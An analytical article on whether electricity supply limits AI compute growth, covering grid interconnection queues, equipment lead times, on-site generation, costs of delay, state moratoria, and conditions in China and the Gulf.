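A developer that wants to sell a new power plant's electricity to the public grid joins an interconnection queue. The grid operator simulates the network with the new plant, finds the lines and substations that would overload, and tells the developer which upgrades to pay for. Many developers withdraw at that point, and the operator may have to redo its studies for the remaining projects. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which tracks American queues, counted about 2,300 GW of generation and storage in them at the end of 2024, about 1.7 times the combined capacity of all existing American power plants. Only about 13 percent of the capacity that joined between 2000 and 2019 had opened, and a typical plant that opened in 2023 did so nearly five years after its connection request.

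Texas connects new plants faster because its grid operator, ERCOT, does so before strengthening the rest of the network, and then restricts the plants' output when lines are full. In January 2025 the ERCOT queue held 153 GW of solar, 165 GW of storage, 38 GW of wind and 28 GW of gas, though many of these projects were speculative.

Data centers also have to wait for electricity. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, the wait had reached as much as seven years by 2025, according to CSIS. The local utility may need new power plants, and it also needs substations and lines, both of which require large transformers to raise or lower the voltage.

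Transformers have been scarce for several years. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that the average US wait in mid-2025 was 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power plants to the grid. Prices of large power transformers had risen by about 77 percent since 2019. Manufacturers have responded much as the turbine makers have. In October 2026 GE Vernova agreed to buy Trench Group, which makes bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current into a transformer. Siemens Energy's grid business is its fastest-growing and most profitable division.

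Long-distance transmission lines can take even longer. A new line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). Some take much longer, because a line needs permission from many landowners and public agencies. The developers of SunZia, a roughly 550-mile line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, began planning in 2006 and started construction in 2023.

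### Which steps can overlap?

Fabs are slower than most generators that a developer can put on its own site, but faster than long lines and new reactors.

| Item | Approximate wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells, small order | 3 months | Bloom Energy |
| Data center building | 8 months to 2 years | Patel, Epoch AI |
| Piston engines | 15 to 24 months | SemiAnalysis |
| Smaller gas turbines | 1 to 3 years | SemiAnalysis |
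| Off-grid solar with batteries | 2 years | Baranko and colleagues |
| Memory fab, construction | 2 years | Patel |
| Large transformers | 2.5 years | Wood Mackenzie |
| Logic fab, construction | 2 to 3 years | Patel |
| Logic fab, construction and start of volume production | 3 to 4 years | Patel, TSMC's Arizona schedule |
| Large gas turbine, delivery | 3 to 5 years | Jaffe, S&P Global |
| Restarted reactor | 4 years | CSIS |
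| Long transmission line | 4 to 8 years, sometimes over 15 | International Energy Agency, SunZia |
| Grid connection in Northern Virginia | up to 7 years | CSIS |
| New reactor, construction only | 10 years | Vogtle |

A developer with enough money can order turbines, transformers and chips and start construction at the same time. Patel says a large part of Google's spending in 2026 goes to deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. When all these steps run at the same time, the slowest one determines the opening date.

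Other steps have to happen in order. A utility can't design a grid upgrade before it has studied the request, or build a line before it has the land and permits. A gas plant can't run before its pipeline is complete, and an unfinished pipeline has held up Oracle's project in New Mexico. Fabs follow a similar sequence, in which companies build the cleanroom, install the machines and then raise the yield.

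Suppose a site needs two years for its building, two and a half for transformers and five for a large turbine, and then another year to install the equipment. If the developer orders everything on the first day, the site opens in six years. Replacing the turbine with piston engines that arrive in two years cuts this to three and a half years. The transformers are then the slowest item, so getting the engines even sooner wouldn't open the site any earlier.

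### Power plants at the data center

Behind-the-meter generation lets a developer avoid the grid queue. Patel expects it to supply about half of the data-center capacity that American companies add toward the end of the decade. xAI used it early at its Memphis data center, renting gas generators on trailers because the wait for grid power was too long.

Generators of this kind are less efficient than large combined-cycle plants and can cost as much as $3,500 per kilowatt instead of $1,500. For the 1.5 GW of generation needed to supply a gigawatt of critical IT capacity, the difference is as much as $3 billion. Developers accept this because a year's delay would lose them about $10 billion in rent, at Patel's working figure. A site without a grid connection also needs its own spare generators for breakdowns and maintenance, whereas customers on a grid share them.

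On-site gas plants still need a pipeline and air pollution permits. CSIS attributes the strong growth of gas plants in Texas and the Southeast to easier permitting and nearby pipelines. The biggest sites may use combined-cycle turbines anyway, which puts them in the same order queue as other buyers. Meta's 2 GW data center in Louisiana, for example, will have two combined-cycle plants.

### Using less power at the peak

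Data centers can also get power quickly from plants that already exist. Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest and coldest hours of the year, so many plants stand idle the rest of the time. The United States uses about 4,000 TWh a year, an average of roughly 460 GW, while demand peaks at about 760 GW. A data center that can cut its use during the few hours near the peak can use spare capacity the rest of the year.

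Norris and colleagues (2025), of Duke University, estimated how much new demand the grid could absorb this way in *Rethinking Load Growth*. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, the organizations that match supply and demand in each region. Together these cover about 95 percent of the national peak. The researchers assumed that each region could again supply the highest summer and winter demand it had already met. They added a constant new load to every hour and, whenever the total exceeded the old seasonal peak, cut the new load by the excess. They raised the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of the electricity it would have used in a year without them.

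| Share of energy cut | New load the grid could absorb | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

In 88 percent of the hours with power cuts, the new load would keep at least half its power. A data center could cover the gap with batteries or backup generators, move work to another site, or slow its chips. If a gigawatt site that rents for $10 billion a year simply lost 0.25 percent of its computing, it would lose about $25 million, far less than it would lose by waiting a year for power. Google agreed in August 2025 to reduce machine-learning work at peak times for two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority.

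The 76 GW is an upper limit on what flexibility alone could provide in 2025. Norris and colleagues did not model the power lines within each region, and a region with plenty of spare generation may have no line to carry it to a particular site. Utilities also schedule much of their plant maintenance for spring and autumn, when demand is low, and will have fewer chances to do it if data centers fill those months. New data centers have been using up this spare capacity. Patel forecasts about 25 GW of new site load in 2026, a third of the 76 GW, although some of those sites have their own generators.

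Patel similarly argues that utilities could free up about 200 GW, or 20 percent of a grid of roughly a terawatt, if they built enough batteries or peaker plants that run only a few hours a year. This is well above Duke's 126 GW, partly because Patel includes new equipment, whereas Duke counted only existing plants. Patel admits that the necessary regulatory changes would not be easy.

### How much electricity will data centers want?

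Forecasts of electricity use by American data centers differ widely. The data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028, or roughly 7 to 12 percent, and Patel expects 10 percent that year. CSIS, using data from Patel's firm, wrote that more than 80 GW of capacity could open by 2030 and might use over 800 TWh a year.

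The CSIS figure is probably too high for that amount of capacity. A constant draw of 80 GW uses only 701 TWh a year. If the 80 GW is critical IT capacity, the sites would draw about 100 GW at full load with cooling and losses, but they would have to average more than 90 percent of that to reach 800 TWh. At Epoch AI's estimate of 60 to 80 percent, they would use about 525 to 700 TWh.

Amory Lovins, an energy analyst who co-founded the research institute RMI, argued in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025) that such forecasts are inflated. He compared them to a prediction the coal industry promoted in 1999, that computers would soon use half of American electricity. Utilities and investors built many power plants they didn't need, and 25 years later data centers still used less than 5 percent. Duplicate requests from developers also exaggerate demand. In Texas, requests from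 large new customers passed 200 GW by late 2025, more than twice ERCOT's record peak of about 85 GW. Utilities have little reason to correct such numbers, because regulators usually let them earn a return on whatever they build.

Lovins is right about the queues, and a utility that built for every request would waste a great deal of money. But the argument has so far been a poor forecast of AI demand. American data centers more than doubled their electricity use between 2018 and 2023. Since then, AI compute has kept growing fast, and rents for old chips have risen. Better chips use less electricity per calculation, but companies have used the savings to do more calculations.

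### Could hundreds of gigawatts arrive by 2030?

Patel thinks that the alternatives (engines, small turbines, fuel cells and solar with batteries) will each supply tens of gigawatts, and together hundreds. CSIS called electricity the most binding constraint on American computing, and Morgan Stanley expected a shortfall through 2028. PJM, the Midwestern operator MISO and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, have warned that reserve margins are thinning. CSIS connects the thinning margins to supply failures in California in 2020, Texas in 2021 and the Southeast in 2022.

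Much of the disagreement is about what counts as supply. CSIS took its demand data from Patel's firm, so the two mostly agree about how much capacity developers want. CSIS wrote that the country had effectively no spare generating capacity, and that every new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of effective capacity in the same region. That is true if operators insist on full power during the peak. If they accept a few brief power cuts each year, the grid could supply tens of gigawatts of new data centers before anyone builds a plant, according to Duke's figures. CSIS also mentioned on-site gas but concentrated on plants that serve the grid, whereas Patel expects half of the new supply to bypass the grid.

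American companies have built gas plants quickly before, adding more than 220 GW between 2001 and 2005, or about 44 GW a year. In 2025, CSIS cited official data showing nearly 30 GW of new gas plants due by 2030, and a wider S&P survey that found more than 70 GW. Those totals would cover only part of what AI companies want, so Patel's case depends on equipment that such surveys may miss.

Patel's case is stronger for 2027 and 2028 than for 2030. If half of the world's EUV machines made AI chips in 2030, they could make enough that year to fill about 110 GW of critical IT capacity. Patel says over 70 percent of AI data centers are in the United States. At that share, nearly 80 GW of that capacity would be at American sites, which would need about 115 GW of new generating capacity in one year. That is more than two and a half times the average pace of the gas boom, and a total of 200 or 300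 GW would cover only two or three years of such growth. Companies would also need to have ordered much of the equipment by 2028.

Even then, labor may be scarcer than generators. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, noted that the 1.2 GW site in Abilene had about 5,000 workers at its peak. At that rate, the 20 GW expected in 2026 would take about 83,000 people, and 100 GW would take more than 400,000. The United States has about 800,000 electricians, and not all of them could do the work. Dylan Patel called labor a "humongous constraint" but said higher wages and new methods could overcome it. He expected electricians' wages to double or triple again.

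The main remedy would be to move work from the site to factories. Manufacturers in Asia could assemble a two-megawatt block that takes in high-voltage power and delivers the direct current the racks need, or ship a whole row of racks with its cooling and cables installed. Workers on the site would have far fewer connections to make. Patel expects that companies may suffer delays if they adopt these methods early and will run short of workers if they adopt them late. Fabs in Arizona also need electricians and pipefitters, so a shortage of them could slow American chip production as well as the power supply.

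## If electricity is a small part of the cost, how can it be the limit?

Power from the engines, small turbines and fuel cells that might supply hundreds of gigawatts by 2030 costs more than grid power, but AI companies can usually afford it. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) calls power's share of the total cost of AI compute "mostly insignificant". If buyers can pay almost any price, something other than price must explain a lasting shortage of electricity.

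### The price of power and the price of waiting

At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity for a constant draw of one gigawatt costs about $530 million a year. The same gigawatt rented for $10 billion to $13 billion a year in March 2026, so electricity took 4 to 5 percent of the rent. Even at the 15 cents per kilowatt-hour that Bernstein assumed, it would take only 10 to 13 percent. Compare what a higher price and a later opening each cost the owner:

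| Change to a one-gigawatt site | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|
| Electricity costs $120 per megawatt-hour instead of $60 | $0.53 billion a year |
| Generators cost $3,500 per kilowatt instead of $1,500 | $2 billion per gigawatt of generators, once |
| The site opens a month late | $0.8 to $1.1 billion in rent |
| The site opens a year late | $10 to $13 billion in rent |

The more expensive generators add 4 percent to the cost of a $50 billion site, or 6 percent if the site needs 1.5 GW of them. An owner who bought all 1.5 GW and paid double for electricity for six years would spend about $6.2 billion extra, which is less than the rent from opening one year earlier.

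But the table overstates the loss for a developer who hasn't bought the chips yet. Spread over six years, $50 billion comes to $8.3 billion a year, and a developer who learns of a delay in time can postpone most of that spending. At a rent of $10 billion, that developer would lose only about $95 million in profit per month of delay. At the $40 billion that buyers were paying for short contracts in October, the loss would be about $2.6 billion a month. So paying heavily for speed makes sense if the chips are already in a warehouse or if rents are well above those of cheap long contracts.

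### Epoch AI's case that power is less of a bottleneck

*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter by Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain, argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky defended the same view for Epoch AI in July 2026, starting with the history of American electricity. Power generation had not grown for decades, but neither had demand, and the price after inflation had stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s, so slow growth doesn't show that the country is unable to build.

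Energy costs little compared with hardware, so companies willing to pay for chips can probably pay for power too. Ostrovsky then names ways to get that power. xAI used gas turbines to get a 140 MW data center running in 122 days. Solar power can help, although batteries usually run out after a few hours. Data centers could also use the grid's spare capacity if they cut their draw at peak times, as in the Duke study.

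Ostrovsky also writes that, if the trend continues, American AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030, compared with an average of 120 GW for all of American industry in 2025. Training one model might need 10 GW, while the largest American power plant can produce about 7 GW, but companies could connect several data centers by fiber-optic cable and train across them. Ostrovsky concludes that supply will "probably" keep up, though utilities could fall behind and cause shortages.

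The weakest step in the argument is to infer from flat prices that supply can grow by 100 GW in a few years, because prices stayed flat while demand barely changed. Ostrovsky acknowledges that the United States has seen no similar growth since the 1980s. Anthropic, which expects American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028, blames the difficulty on an energy system that is no longer used to growing. Anthropic would benefit from faster permits and grid connections, but it also expects trouble getting power despite having a lot of money to pay for it.

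Critics often compare the growth of data centers' power demand with that of the grid. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, reports the insurance broker Howden's figures of 19 percent a year for data centers and 2 percent for the grid. The gap matters less while data centers use a small share of electricity. They used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, so growth of 19 percent would add less than 1 percent to the total. If they reach 10 percent in 2028, as Patel expects, the same growth rate would add 1.9 percent and use nearly all of the grid's expansion.

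xAI's fast construction has held up better than one might expect from a single 140 MW example. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, the gas plant that supplies SpaceX's data centers from Southaven, Mississippi, grew from 27 turbines with about 495 MW in February 2026 to 69 turbines with more than 1.2 GW in July. That is over 700 MW in five months, at a company that was willing to pay for speed.

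### What money can't speed up

Utilities don't sell connections to the highest bidder. Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues describe a typical case in which a utility agrees to supply 500 MW in 2027 and later postpones this to 2029 because the transformers or high-voltage breakers won't arrive in time. Developers now often have to pay deposits or promise to pay for power whether they use it or not. The data-center company Switch arranged a multibillion-dollar credit facility in 2026 to back obligations like these. In many cases the utility pays no penalty if it is late, so the developer's money holds its place in the queue but doesn't guarantee when the power will arrive.

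A company with a serious project also has trouble standing out from speculators. Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, estimate that developers have asked American utilities and grid operators for about a terawatt. In Ohio, the utility AEP had requests for 35 GW in mid-2024, 68 percent of it from developers who didn't control the land. In Texas, tens of gigawatts of new requests arrived each month during 2025, but officials approved just over one gigawatt in a year.

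Where a market does exist, a high price may come too late. PJM buys promises of future generating capacity at auction. For the year beginning in mid-2027, it bought about 134 GW, after allowing for breakdowns and bad weather. This left a reserve margin of 14.4 percent, about 6.5 GW short of the 20 percent target. Gillett also cites PJM's failure to buy enough in 2025. The auction can pay an owner to keep an old plant open, but a new gas plant takes at least four years at current equipment lead times, so none could be ready by 2027 at any price.

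Equipment factories have a similar problem. The slowest part of a gas turbine to make is its blades, which are single crystals of nickel alloy. They contain scarce metals such as yttrium, which China has put under export controls. A buyer who pays more can get a turbine sooner, but another buyer then gets one later. AI companies as a group can gain if that other buyer is a foreign utility, but not if it is another AI company.

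Pandey and colleagues report that an air-pollution permit for on-site generators can take a year or more, even in Texas. xAI avoided a slow process in Tennessee by building its power plant just across the border in Mississippi. These permits protect neighbors from harmful pollution. University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide levels, which can worsen lung disease, rose sharply in parts of Memphis near xAI's first data center after the company installed gas turbines.

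Regulators also have to consider households, whose bills can rise if an AI company bids up the wholesale price of electricity. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose 76 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and Ostrovsky writes that an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. But Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where electricity demand grew faster tended to have lower retail prices, because utilities could spread the fixed costs of the grid over more sales. So data centers don't always raise household bills, but voters may still blame them. Arshad writes that voters "tightened the squeeze" on data centers in November 2026.

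Better rules might release more power than higher prices would. The Council on Foreign Relations uses the Duke study to argue that about 100 GW of data centers, worth more than $2 trillion, could connect without new power plants or lines. The study left out local lines, so the true figure is probably lower. Ostrovsky objects that data centers would already be cutting their power use at the peak if it were easy.

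### If AI revenue disappoints

The argument that AI companies can outbid other users depends on what compute earns. The highest electricity price that a new site can pay without losing money is its rent minus its yearly construction cost, divided by the energy it uses. With $50 billion spread over six years and 8.76 TWh a year, leaving out interest, staff and maintenance, the results are:

| Yearly rent for one gigawatt | Highest affordable electricity price |
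|---|---|
| $8.5 billion | $19 per megawatt-hour |
| $10 billion | $190 |
| $13 billion | $530 |
| $40 billion | $3,600 |

By Ostrovsky's figures, the average American electricity price has been roughly $150 to $200 per megawatt-hour since 2000, adjusted for inflation. A planned data center that expects $10 billion in rent therefore couldn't offer much more than ordinary customers pay. If rent fell 15 percent, to $8.5 billion, a new site couldn't pay even $60 per megawatt-hour. A data center expecting $40 billion could outbid nearly everyone, including Bitcoin miners, for whom electricity is the main running cost.

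A finished site can tolerate much higher electricity prices than a planned one, because its owner has already paid for the building and chips. At a rent of $8.5 billion, the owner would have reason to keep the site running until electricity cost about $970 per megawatt-hour. A fall in AI revenue would therefore stop new projects long before it closed existing ones.

AI companies have spent far ahead of their revenue before. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025) estimated that data-center investment on behalf of OpenAI and Anthropic was about $100 billion in 2025, five times the revenue the two companies expected. Revenue has grown quickly since then, but estimates of how much a gigawatt earns vary widely. In March 2026, Patel estimated that Anthropic would need about 4 GW to earn another $60 billion a year, or $15 billion per gigawatt. In August, Ontiveros and colleagues estimated over $100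 billion per gigawatt for OpenAI and Anthropic by simulating customers who pay full price for the companies' best models. That is closer to a maximum than an average, because they also use chips for research, training and cheaper subscriptions.

Buyers' actual spending is firmer evidence. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If that spending stopped growing, the power shortage would ease, but only because demand had become the limit on AI compute.

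### What companies paid for speed

In October 2025, OpenAI and Oracle ordered a 2.3 GW gas plant for a site in Texas, the largest on-site order at the time. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 GW of on-site generating capacity in 2026, including 2.7 GW with the oil company Chevron. One order went to Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power product. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* puts that order at $1.25 billion. According to Pandey and colleagues, the turbines will provide 1.2 GW, so they cost about $1,000 per kilowatt before installation.

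Developers are also accepting lower reliability. Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues write that Meta targets only 99 percent uptime at many of its own AI data centers and gives them no backup generators. Being down 1 percent of the time means losing about 88 hours a year, or $100 million of a $10 billion annual rent, while a full set of backup generators costs about $1 billion per gigawatt. Tolerating some outages also makes a site's own power plant cheaper, because it needs fewer spare generators.

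Generator prices are the best test of whether generators were the scarce part. If a gigawatt of compute earns $10 billion a year and needs 1.5 GW of generating capacity, opening a year earlier is worth up to about $6,700 per kilowatt of generators to an owner who already has the chips. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues gave a full installed cost of $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt for smaller turbines and piston engines. Buyers were therefore paying far less than they could afford, probably because many manufacturers were competing for their orders. By June 2026, Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues were reporting that more turbines had become available on the resale market and that getting around the shortage at the big manufacturers had been "far easier than many had feared".

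Finished compute was selling at a much higher premium. In August 2026, Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that large amounts of compute available within a few months cost up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year, compared with a usual rate of about $12 billion. The $38 billion difference would pay for 1.5 GW of generators seven times over, even at $3,500 per kilowatt. But the difference doesn't reflect the value of electricity alone, because the customers were also getting scarce chips and, in SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google, the right to cancel with 90 days' notice. Together, the two prices suggest that the main shortage in 2026 was of sites with chips, permits and power all ready at the same time, rather than of generators alone.

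AI companies can also shorten the wait for power by ordering equipment years ahead. In *AI is going to run out of power*, Horton (2026) calculates that American AI data centers would need 500 GW by 2035 if they kept growing tenfold every five years. That would use about 4,400 TWh a year, more than all American customers use now. Enough generators for 500 GW, with a 20 percent reserve, would cost around $1.2 trillion at $2,000 per kilowatt. AI companies could afford this over a decade, since it is about a year and a half of their current spending on data centers, which Horton puts at $800 billion a year. But they would have to order much of the equipment, along with the necessary power lines and pipelines, before knowing whether AI revenue would grow enough to pay for it.

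## Does electricity limit compute everywhere or only in some places?

Horton's 500 GW is a forecast for the United States alone, and most warnings about electricity also concern one country or region. A company that can't get power in one place can often build in another, as Bitcoin miners have done for years. A local shortage limits the world's compute only if chips can't go elsewhere, or if nowhere else has power to spare.

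### Why chips go to the power

Electricity is hard to move because long transmission lines take years to build, and even the highest-capacity lines in the United States carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, according to Epoch AI's October 2025 report *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. Chips are easy to move because they are worth so much for their size that flying a rack of them to another continent adds little to its cost. By Bernstein's figures, a Rubin rack costs $9.1 million, and at $60 per megawatt-hour it would use about $150,000 of electricity a year.

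Data is even easier to move. A signal crosses 1,000 kilometers of optical fiber in five milliseconds, and burying a cable costs about $53,000 per kilometer. Training can happen almost anywhere because no user is waiting for a reply. Distance also matters little for chatbots, since their answers often take seconds to produce and a data center 10,000 kilometers away adds only about a tenth of a second.

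In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modeled the value of a 100 MW AI data center over twelve years in each of ten countries. They estimated that an American site would be worth roughly $10 billion and calculated how much of that the owner would lose if conditions got worse.

| Change to the site | Loss in lifetime value |
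|---|---|
| It opens a year late | $550 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| The state ends typical tax incentives | $338 million |
| It opens three months late | $178 million |
| It has a hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

A year's delay costs less than a quarter of a year's revenue, which is a little under $2.4 billion, because most of the revenue is postponed rather than lost. Delay still matters more than anything else in the table. The paper estimates that a large data center takes about 22 months from project approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

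Countries differ little in other ways, because chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the upfront cost and sell for similar prices everywhere. In the model, the UAE is the most valuable location and the United States is second. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. This roughly limits the harm an American power shortage could do, because a developer who is free to leave would build in Finland rather than wait much more than an extra year, at least until the good sites there were full.

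The model relies mostly on public data, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues call its conclusions tentative. They want allied governments to approve projects faster, and a large estimated cost of delay supports that case. Companies have not moved abroad in large numbers so far. About three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing was in the United States in 2025, though Patel said in March 2026 that construction was speeding up in Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India.

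### What keeps compute in place

Some uses of AI need a data center nearby. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that latency, the time a request takes to travel to the server and back, matters little for most AI today. It would matter more for self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation, although some of those can run on a chip in the device instead of in a data center.

Laws also tie some work to a country. Many governments require companies to process certain personal or official data at home, and copyright law may make it hard to train large models in some places. If a German customer's data has to stay in Germany, cheap power in Texas doesn't help, and the full 42-month wait applies. So electricity can limit one country's compute even when the world as a whole has plenty.

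Governments also control where chips may go. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones, which affects China and the Gulf most.

### Virginia and Texas

Most relocation so far has happened within the United States. Virginia has more operating data centers than any other state, but a new one in Northern Virginia may wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Texas has the second most, and a quarter of the country's planned AI construction, according to CNN figures quoted in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026).

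Developers like Texas because they can build there quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that connecting a project takes two to three years on the Texas grid and five to seven years elsewhere in the United States. OpenAI's Abilene site received its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying, and its first 147 MW were running after 13 months. In Mumbai, by contrast, Colt needed six years after buying land to open a 100 MW data center.

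The speed has attracted far more requests than Texas can serve. Webb (2026) reports in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* that by August 2026, developers were asking to connect projects totaling 474 GW to the grid run by ERCOT, more than five times its record demand. ERCOT planned to approve projects in groups. Its officials estimated that up to 200 GW could qualify for the first group, and that developers would most likely build 65 GW of that by 2032. That would be about 11 GW a year, slightly less than half the site load Patel expected the whole country to add in 2026.

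Texas could therefore absorb much of what Virginia can't, but only if it continues to approve projects.

### Local votes and moratoria

In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to approve no more grid connections for data centers until they had audited the projects' water use, tax breaks and ownership. Nine months earlier, he had called Texas the "epicenter of AI development." In September, he also halted the data centers' environmental permits.

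The halt was partial and short. Two advocacy groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott's order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). Abbott then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, and the state was issuing permits again by November 16 (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). Hinojosa has promised a stricter pause, with no new permits until the legislature passes laws on electricity bills, water, subsidies and local consent. The legislature normally meets every second year, next in January 2027, so a pause that began then could last a few months if lawmakers agreed quickly and much longer if they didn't.

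In July, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to pause new data centers that need more than 50 MW, while officials study their effects. Projects totaling more than 12 GW, not all of them data centers, were seeking connections there, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Lawmakers in fourteen states had introduced bills to restrict new sites. In most states, at least one city or county had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

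The election showed how widespread the opposition was. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centers in all but one. Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) identifies the exception as Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) counts votes in 13 states and finds nearly the same result. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Some of its towns banned only sites above 25 MW, while others banned all data centers. Some of these votes blocked an existing project, and others came before any developer had proposed one.

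A ban in one town usually sends the developer to another, and the country has thousands of counties, so 41 local votes have little effect on national capacity. State policy matters far more. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for pauses, and Democrats won control of the commission that regulates Georgia's utilities. If Texas has a quarter of planned American construction, and the United States keeps about 70 percent of the world's, a long freeze in Texas would affect roughly a sixth of the world's planned AI capacity. Most of the effect would come after 2027, since Hinojosa's pause would apply only to new permits.

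Incentives are also becoming less common in state data-center bills. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that about 11 percent of the latest bills proposed new or larger incentives, down from 32 percent in the previous count.

These limits are political, so new power plants wouldn't remove them, though cheaper household electricity might weaken the opposition. In March, Patel argued that developers could avoid slow permits by building in the middle of Texas. That argument is weaker now, but developers can still look to the other 49 states and many other countries.

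### China: enough power, too few chips

In China the scarce input is chips. China generated about 9,500 TWh of electricity in 2023, more than twice as much as the United States. David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, said in *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025) that the country's capacity has always exceeded peak demand by at least 80 to 100 percent, compared with about 15 percent in American regions. The Chinese figure probably overstates the spare capacity if it counts wind and solar at full nameplate capacity. But Fishman also said that idle coal plants could cover a sudden rise in demand, and that officials see data centers as a way to "soak up oversupply."

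Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that China has enough power and land to run every AI chip it can plausibly make. They estimate that it made only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, presumably counting the chips TSMC makes for American companies as American, and expect 1 to 2 percent in 2026. American export controls also limit the chips Chinese companies can buy. China had about 14 percent of the world's advanced AI computing in 2025.

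For Chinese AI, the shadow price of electricity is close to zero and that of advanced chips is high, so another power plant would add almost no compute. A country with electricity to spare but few advanced chips has good reason to use less efficient ones, such as the 7-nanometer chips that Chinese companies make.

Electricity is still a local limit in China, because most people live in the east, while the west has more spare energy and a cooler climate. In early 2022 the government launched a program called Eastern Data and Western Compute to build data centers in the western provinces, according to the Washington Examiner's *Energy, infrastructure, and America’s hidden arms race with China*. An American developer might choose Texas over Virginia for the same reason, but in China the government plans the move for the whole country.

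### The Gulf: fast approval and a war

The UAE ranks first in the Carnegie model because it can move quickly. Its officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, so developers don't have to deal with separate utilities, regulators and landowners. Gulf states also advertise plentiful energy and capital, but these matter less than speed in the model.

The model's main estimates leave out the war between the United States and Iran. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. The war also disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which receive building materials, and a crisis developed around the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf states ship much of their oil and gas. Phillips-Robins and colleagues added two war scenarios to their model.

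| Scenario | Value of a UAE site compared with an American one |
|---|---|
| No war | 3.5 percent higher |
| Short war: 6 months' delay, 10 percent higher building costs, insurance at 0.5 percent of investment a year | 1.7 percent lower |
| Long war: 12 months' delay, 20 percent higher building costs, insurance at 1 percent | 7.8 percent lower |

Even the long-war scenario may be too mild. The paper cites an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. That is five times the rate in the long-war scenario, though an owner might insure only part of a site. In April, Epoch AI judged that a long Hormuz crisis would probably not derail the growth of AI compute, but could slow construction and reduce Gulf investment in AI.

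The Gulf states also generate too little electricity to replace the United States as a location for AI data centers. Together they produced just over 800 TWh in 2023. Data centers with 10 GW of site load would use about 60 TWh a year, which the region could probably supply, but 100 GW would take about three quarters of its 2023 output.

US export licensing is another limit. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses for exports of the most advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, partly out of concern that China might get access to them. A Gulf site with power and a finished building may still have to wait for a license. Like China, it would then be short of chips, though for a different reason, and more electricity wouldn't help.

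### One training run at many sites

Epoch AI designed a 10 GW training run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. A 4,800-kilometer fiber network connects the sites. The design tests whether a large training run needs all its chips in one place, as developers used to assume. If it did, the largest models would depend on finding a single site with enough power for the whole run, however much spare power existed elsewhere.

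Every site holds a copy of the model. During training, each one processes its share of a batch of text and works out how the model should change. The sites then combine their results, update their copies and start the next batch. The design works only if this exchange is short compared with the calculation:

1. The model trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, in batches of 1.1 billion, so it needs about 1.8 million updates.
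2. To finish in 100 days, the sites must complete an update every 4.8 seconds.
3. The signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel around the network. With a connection of 6 petabits (6 million billion bits) a second, the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds.
4. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take at most 5 percent longer, or five days.

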